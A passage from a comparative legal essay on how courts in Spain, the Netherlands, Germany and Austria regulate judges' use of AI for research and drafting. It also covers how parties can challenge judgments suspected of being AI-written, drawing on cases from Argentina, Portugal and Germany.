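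The ban on drafting judgments with AI may also be temporary. The judiciary's strategy, published in English as *Responsible and innovative*, rules out AI for "judicial findings" and gives a robot judge as its example. But it leaves open the possibility of AI-prepared draft judgments once the judiciary can meet the requirements for high-risk systems. These positions are compatible only if writing a judgment is separate from deciding the case, and *Cerovšek* gives some reason to doubt that.

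The Rotterdam District Court has tested AI for drafting in criminal cases. *AI assists Dutch court in drafting criminal verdicts* reports that the AI helped write the reasons for the sentence using only general information about the case. This kept private data out of the system but limited how closely the draft could be tailored to the defendant. Judges made the decisions and reviewed the drafts with the clerk, and the court told the parties about the use of AI after the trial.

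In the same presentation, van den Hurk and Klaar propose rules for a possible next step, in which judges would use a language model to search criminal files that often exceed 1,000 pages. A model may process such a file in fragments and show the judge only a selection, so she cannot see what it left out. Their rules would bar a model from establishing facts, identifying the decisive evidential issues, writing the reasons for a finding of guilt or proposing a sentence. They also advise judges to keep words such as "intent" out of their prompts, because the model will then look for facts that fit.

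In one of their examples, a judge asks a model what the "created" date of a Windows file means. The model replies that the date gives the exact moment the file first appeared on the device and strongly suggests that a user saved it. The judge then treats the date as the start of the offence and ignores the defence's argument that the computer stored the file automatically. The model's answer has effectively settled a disputed point, although the judge asked only for general background information.

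To reduce such risks, they propose that judges read the file and make a provisional analysis before consulting the model. Judges should then use a second prompt, preferably to a different model, to look for missing information and alternative explanations. A panel that follows the first answer must make clear in its deliberations why it rejects the second.

Van den Hurk and Klaar cite Henseler and Aben, who argue that nobody needs to disclose a hint from a model if the later steps can be checked without it. Van den Hurk and Klaar accept this for the written justification of the evidence but not for how judges form their view, since a hint can determine which facts judges look for. Their proposal is stricter about the order of work than Spain's Instruction, which is weakest on this point. But the proposal comes from two specialists and is not a rule of the Dutch judiciary.

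### Recommendations in Germany and a guideline in Austria

In May 2026 the presidents of Germany's highest regional courts and of the Federal Court of Justice adopted the *Grundlagenpapier 2026 zum Einsatz von KI und algorithmischen Systemen in der Justiz* (2026), with seven recommendations:

1. Courts should use AI to improve quality, efficiency and speed, not to save staff.
2. AI should help to prepare, structure and standardise work but not replace judicial decisions.
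3. Courts need binding governance, controllable operating environments, control over their data and uniform national standards.
4. The federal states should pool resources and avoid separate or parallel developments.
5. The state should invest heavily in infrastructure and specialists, and give all courts access to available tools.
6. Staff must receive compulsory training.
7. AI should make information and the courts more accessible to the public, alongside the existing channels.

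The recommendations bind neither judges nor justice ministries. The first addresses the staffing pressure that could lead judges to accept drafts without reading them. The second restates the presidents' view that Germany's Basic Law allows only people to judge.

The recommendations do not cover whether a judge may sign reasons that AI has written, or whether she must tell the parties. A German judge who uses a drafting tool therefore has to rely on general constitutional and procedural law and the rules of her own state or court. The presidents call for binding governance and national standards, which suggests that they do not consider the existing rules sufficient.

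Austria gives judges even less guidance. It is unclear whether the Justice Ministry's guideline against putting case data into public AI services binds judges in their judicial work. The ministry has a stronger case for this guideline than it would for a rule on how judges reason, because judges have to follow data protection law anyway. The guideline is therefore most likely to bind judges on the disclosure of case data, which is where the Spanish council found an offence. Austria's new statute on automated notices applies to administrative authorities and gives judges no guidance.

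The following table shows how each set of rules treats the three uses.

| Rules | Binding on courts? | Research use | Drafting use | Deciding use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but high-risk duties apply only from December 2027 | Exempt if merely preparatory; high-risk if it materially influences the outcome | Exempt if it only improves reasons the judge has written; otherwise probably high-risk | High-risk; no express ban, but recital 61 calls for a human final decision |
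| CEPEJ guidelines | No | Accepted after successful pilots | Accepted in standardised cases, with full review and disclosure | Rejected |
| Spain, Instruction 2/2026 | Yes | Official tools; private tools only for material from open sources | Official tools only, with complete personal review | Forbidden, though a draft requested before the judge has decided is a grey area |
| Netherlands, judiciary's internal rules | Yes, as internal policy; the Supreme Court is outside the council's authority | Not with case documents | Not allowed at present; tested in Rotterdam | Ruled out |
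| Germany, seven recommendations | No | Encouraged | Not expressly addressed | Rejected |
| Austria, ministry guideline | Unclear for judges | No case data in public AI services | Same limit; no specific rule on drafts | No specific rule; the prevailing reading of the constitution excludes it |

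## Challenging a judgment made with AI

Disciplining a judge leaves the judgment in place. When lawyers in Lisbon accused three appeal judges of using ChatGPT, Portugal's judicial council replied that anyone who disagreed with the ruling had to challenge it in the courts, according to Donn's *AI judgments?*. In Germany, Austria, Spain and the Netherlands, too, a party who suspects that a machine wrote the judgment has to use the ordinary remedies, which legislators designed for human mistakes. As of December 2026, no court in these four countries appears to have annulled a judgment because the judge used AI, so any account of how the remedies would work is mostly inference.

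### Proving that a machine wrote it

The clearest evidence that a judge used AI is a chatbot's reply left in the judgment. In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbing a flat. The judgment contained the line "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". The defence had appealed on other grounds, and the appeal judges found the line while checking the judgment's reasons. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, 2025), one of them admitted that they would otherwise never have discovered the use of AI.

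Prompts or chatbot text left in a judgment mostly expose careless judges. *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) points out that a more careful judge could have delegated just as much and deleted the text. Leftover text also doesn't show how much the judge delegated. According to The Portugal Post, a disciplinary panel concluded that a Spanish magistrate who left prompts in a judgment had used ChatGPT as an aid and not as a substitute for judging.

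Invented citations are more common but harder to interpret. The Lisbon lawyers became suspicious because of odd expressions, careless Portuguese and references to articles of law that do not exist, according to Portugal Resident's *Three judges under suspicion of ‘cheating’ with artificial intelligence*. An invented precedent is good evidence that nobody checked the text, but weaker evidence that the judge used AI, because she may have copied the citation from a lawyer's brief. The landlord in the rent dispute should therefore search both sides' briefs first. In Germany, she should also ask the court named in the citation whether the judgment exists, because German courts publish only a small share of their decisions and a real one may be missing from every database.

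The Lisbon lawyers also ran the ruling through detection software. One program, GPTZero, gave a 99 percent probability that AI had written part of it, according to Donn in *Judges’ alleged ‘AI cheating’ forces opening of official inquiry*. A court should not take such a figure at face value. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI-written judgments and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. If AI wrote 200 of 10,000 judgments, the detector would flag 180 of those and 98 written by people, so about a third of the flagged judgments would be human work. The error rate could be higher for judgments than for other texts because judgments are full of set phrases. Detection software also can't show whether the judge decided the case herself and used AI only to word her reasons.

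The three Lisbon judges denied using AI and suggested that the lawyers' language might breach their duty of courtesy. The judicial council at first saw no reason to act, but changed its mind in early 2025 under pressure from twelve lawyers. Despite its title, the OECD's *Portuguese Judge Disciplined for Using AI to Draft Court Ruling* reports only that the council opened disciplinary proceedings.

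### Secrecy and disclosure

A party who sees signs that a judge used a chatbot will want to see what the judge typed. The German Code of Civil Procedure lets parties inspect the case file, but it excludes drafts of judgments and any work supplied to prepare them. A chatbot's draft fits that description well. German judges must also keep their deliberations and votes secret, even after they leave office, and Spanish and Dutch law protect deliberations too. These secrecy rules make most sense for panels, where they let judges disagree freely. A judge who sits alone deliberates with nobody, so it is less clear that the rules cover her exchange with a chatbot.

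No binding rule in force in the four countries appears to oblige judges to tell the parties about every use of AI. The EU AI Act's duty to inform people will apply only from December 2027 and only to high-risk systems. The Portugal Post reports that Portugal's judicial council has recommended that judges expressly declare in the judgment when they have used AI. In its recitals, CSM (2026) treats any use of AI by a judicial authority as high-risk, which is broader than the Act. If courts adopted that reading, the Act's duty would cover far more tools.

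Where judges have no duty to disclose their use of AI, a party can still ask the judge for an explanation. In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court asked for one from the Cartagena judge who had printed his ChatGPT questions in a ruling. He said that he had decided the case before he consulted the chatbot, and the court accepted this and found he had not delegated the decision. Giammalva Bonfigli objects that nobody can check such a statement and that every judge will learn to make it. A time-stamped record from the court's own system would be better evidence, but the court has no such record if the judge used a private chatbot at home.

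For the party, it is therefore much easier to attack what the judgment contains than how the judge produced it.

### Germany

German law treats a few defects as so serious that the higher court presumes they affected the result. These absolute grounds of appeal include a wrongly composed court and a judgment without reasons.

The rule on composition might apply if a system set the outcome and the judge merely signed. Germany's federal courts have held that a bench is wrongly composed if one of its judges slept through an important part of the hearing. A judge who adopted a machine's figure without ever examining the file was arguably also present in name only. A court might want as much proof as in the cases on sleeping judges, where closed eyes are not enough and the party has to describe clearer signs of sleep, such as snoring. A suspiciously smooth text would probably not be enough to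 show that the judge had left the decision to a machine.

The ground of missing reasons does not cover reasons that are merely poor or mistaken. But in 1993 the joint senate of Germany's supreme federal courts held that reasons count as missing if the judges complete them more than five months after pronouncing the judgment. After that long, the text no longer reliably records what the judges had in mind. The landlord could argue the same about reasons that a machine found after the judge had settled on 10 percent, and *Cerovšek* would support her argument. The court could answer that a judge who reads a draft the same week can still compare it with what she remembers.

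Both grounds belong to the appeal on points of law, which a €300 loss will hardly ever reach. For a small case with no appeal, German law offers two other routes:

- With a nullity action, a party can reopen a final judgment if the court was wrongly composed and she could not have raised this on appeal. She has one month from learning of the defect and at most five years from the date the judgment became final. This suits AI use that comes to light late, but she has to prove that the judge did not decide.
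- With a hearing complaint, she asks the same court to continue the case because it violated her right to be heard in a way that mattered to the result. She normally has two weeks. If the court refuses, she has a month to bring a constitutional complaint.

The hearing complaint avoids the problem of secrecy, as the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *2 BvR 1818/23* (2026) illustrates. The buyer of a used Mercedes had sued the manufacturer over diesel emissions. The motor transport authority reported that the car's exhaust treatment switched to a less effective mode after running for as long as the official test lasts, and stayed in that mode until somebody restarted the engine. The manufacturer replied in detail that the system could switch back while the car was running. The Munich Higher Regional Court awarded the buyer €2,064.28, relying on the authority's account and calling it undisputed.

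When the manufacturer complained, the Munich judges deleted the words describing the account as undisputed. They then rejected the complaint, saying they had noted the manufacturer's view but agreed with the authority. On 4 March 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court quashed the judgment. It inferred from the judges' silence on a central point that they had not sufficiently considered it. A court can sometimes repair such a failure by answering a legal argument in its decision on the complaint. But this dispute was about facts, and the judges had still not explained why the manufacturer's account did not raise serious doubt about the authority's.

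A drafting system that reuses passages from similar diesel cases could easily make the same mistake, although this case did not concern AI. The manufacturer did not have to show how the judges had worked or prove that it would have won. The Constitutional Court required only that a more favourable result could not be ruled out. Such a complaint would be much harder to win if a draft had answered the manufacturer's point with two plausible sentences that no judge had thought about.

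### Austria

In Austrian civil cases worth €2,700 or less, a party can still appeal, but generally only on a mistake of law or a ground of nullity. The nullity grounds include a wrongly composed court, a denial of the right to be heard, and missing or unreviewable reasons. If one of these applies, the appeal court sets the judgment aside without asking whether the defect changed the result.

After that she has few options, because Austria has no constitutional complaint against the judgments of ordinary courts. When she appeals, she can ask the Constitutional Court to review the statute that the judge applied. This would help if parliament had authorised machine judgments, but not if a judge had used ChatGPT on their own initiative. A convicted defendant is better placed, because the Supreme Court can reopen a criminal case for a breach of the Convention even before the European Court of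 Human Rights has ruled on it.

### Spain

A party in Spain must first use any available appeal, but judgments on many money claims of up to €3,000 cannot be appealed. She can then file a nullity motion with the court that gave the judgment, under Article 241 of the organic law on the judiciary. The motion must allege a violation of a fundamental right that she could not have raised earlier. She has 20 days to file from the judgment or from discovering the defect, but cannot file more than five years after the judgment. If the motion fails, she has 30 days to bring an *amparo* appeal before the Constitutional Court.

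The Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 31/2026* (2026) shows both steps. A Madrid court had acquitted a man of abusing his wife, and she appealed. The appeal court annulled the acquittal and the whole trial because the recording of his closing words was faulty, which it thought might have harmed his defence. He argued that since he had been acquitted, only a second trial could harm him. The appeal court rejected his nullity motion in December 2024, more than a year after its original decision. In April 2026 the Constitutional Court held that annulling the acquittal had violated his rights.

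The Constitutional Court takes only *amparo* cases of special constitutional significance, and it accepted this one because it had no case law on the problem. A first complaint about a judgment written by AI could qualify for the same reason. But a nullity motion succeeds only if judges admit that they violated a fundamental right themselves, and the judges in this case would not do so even though their mistake was obvious.

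### The Netherlands

In civil cases, the Netherlands allows an appeal if the claim exceeds €1,750. The appeal court can reconsider the facts and the law, so a party may get a proper human decision without proving anything about AI. For claims up to that amount, the party can go only to the Supreme Court, on a few grounds such as a judgment without reasons. In larger cases, the Supreme Court also corrects mistakes of law and inadequate reasoning, but it does not reassess the facts.

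Dutch law also lets a party ask for a judge's recusal if facts could damage the judge's impartiality. The party has to ask before the final judgment, so this helps only if she learns of the AI use during the proceedings, for example because the judge mentions ChatGPT at the hearing. Using a chatbot does not in itself make a judge biased, but a prompt written before the landlord had spoken that asked for reasons to reject her claim could be evidence of bias.

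### Strasbourg

A party must apply to the European Court of Human Rights within four months of the final national decision and must already have raised the same complaint, at least in substance, in the national courts. The main difficulty in a small case is that the Court can reject an application if the applicant has suffered no significant disadvantage. A loss of €300 would probably not be significant enough unless the Court saw an important question of principle in the case.

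If the landlord wins at the European Court of Human Rights, national law determines what happens to the judgment. Germany and Spain let parties ask to reopen a civil case after such a ruling, though Spain allows this only if the violation still has serious effects. Austria and the Netherlands allow reopening in criminal cases but generally not in civil ones, so the landlord would be limited to compensation there.

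### A correct result with two invented precedents

Suppose the judge in the rent dispute allows a 10 percent reduction because the kitchen and bathroom stayed warm. An AI system drafts her reasons and adds that two higher courts have allowed 10 percent in similar cases. Neither judgment exists, but real case law supports the same figure. The landlord, who has lost €300, discovers that the judgments were made up and wants a new trial.

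| Country | Her route | Probable result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Hearing complaint, unless the judge allowed an appeal | Rejected, because the judge can show that real case law leads to the same figure | Proof that the system set the figure, or silence on her argument about notice |
| Austria | Appeal for nullity or a mistake of law | The appeal court corrects the reasons and keeps the €300 | Reasons too defective to review once the inventions are gone |
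| Spain | Appeal if available, otherwise a nullity motion and *amparo* | Rejected, because the error did not decide the case | A judgment that rests on the two precedents alone |
| Netherlands | Supreme Court, on the ground of missing reasons | Rejected, because the judgment contains other reasons | Remaining reasons so empty that they count as none |

She would probably lose in all four countries. If the precedents were only a slip, she should lose, because the tenant did nothing wrong and a second trial would cost both of them more than €300 to reach the same figure.

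The two false citations are more useful to the landlord as evidence. They show that the judge signed at least one passage without checking it, which weakens the presumption that she did her work on the rest. The landlord could then ask whether the judge had read the email of 3 January and where the 10 percent came from. The false citations alone would not oblige a court in any of the four countries to answer those questions, but a German court hearing a nullity action on this basis would find it harder to dismiss the landlord's suspicion as speculation.

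She should also keep the copy of the judgment that the court sent her, because courts can correct obvious mistakes in their judgments. The Munich judges in the diesel case removed the most revealing words from theirs. If a correction deleted the two precedents from her judgment, the new version would no longer contain the best sign that nobody had read the original.

### Whether AI use should annul a judgment automatically

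The Argentine courts disagreed on this question. In October 2025 the appeal judges in Esquel annulled the conviction, although the defence had not raised this ground, and ordered a new trial before another judge. The leftover line introduced the part of the judgment on whether the two main pieces of evidence, camera footage and an expert's comparison of it with the defendant, were valid. The trial judge had not recorded his use of AI or his prompt, so nobody could trace his reasoning or rule out that he had delegated the decision. The lead appeal judge thought he had plainly failed to supervise the system, since he had signed a judgment that still contained its message to him.

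The prosecutors appealed and won. In *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, decided on 13 March 2026, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, the province's highest court, held that a judgment is void only if a defect substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. Courts review a judge's reasons, not the tools used to reach them. Chubut's rules on AI bind judges, but breaking them does not by itself make a judgment void. The court sent the case back for a new panel to decide the defence's original objections to the evidence, so the defendant kept his appeal.

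A great advantage of automatic annulment is that a party does not have to prove the effect of something she is not allowed to see. If she must show concrete harm while the prompts and drafts stay secret, a judge who delegates everything and tidies up the text runs almost no risk of annulment. The law also already accepts that some defects justify annulment whatever their effect on the result. For example, when the wrong judge tried a case, courts do not ask whether the defendant would have been convicted anyway.

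But an automatic rule would also punish honest judges. A judge who disclosed that AI had shortened two sentences would have her judgment annulled, while one who hid that AI had written a whole draft would not, so judges would soon stop disclosing. Losing parties would run every ruling through an AI detector. If a court's own system had drafted 1,000 air passenger judgments, a single successful challenge could cast doubt on all of them. The Strasbourg court saw a similar danger in *Ástráðsson* and added that Iceland did not have to reopen every such case. The Spanish acquittal shows that annulment can violate the rights of someone who has done nothing wrong.

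Each rule suits a different defect. If the system decided the outcome and the judge only signed, it makes little sense to ask whether this changed the result, because there is no judge's decision to compare it with. Annulment should be automatic, as it is for a wrongly composed court. If the judge decided the case but the system made the stated reasons defective, a court should ask whether the error mattered. The German test protects the party well enough here, because a challenge succeeds if a better result was possible.

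In many cases nobody will know whether the judge reached the decision herself, so the outcome will depend on who bears the burden of proof. A fair rule would require the party challenging the judgment to produce a concrete sign of AI use, such as a leftover prompt or an invented precedent that neither side had cited. The court would then have to show from its records, or at least from the judge's detailed explanation, that she had reached the decision herself. If it could not, the judgment would be set aside. None of the four countries has adopted this rule, and it would require judges to reveal a little of what secrecy now protects.

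The Chubut court rejected any such duty, holding that judges need not account for the materials they used or discarded. But it also required human control to be real, critical and completed before judgment. A party can hardly enforce that requirement if nobody has to show that the judge met it. In the robbery case, the leftover line concerned the evidence on which the conviction depended, and the judge had kept no record of what he asked the system to do. The proposed rule would have led to a new trial unless he could give a convincing explanation.
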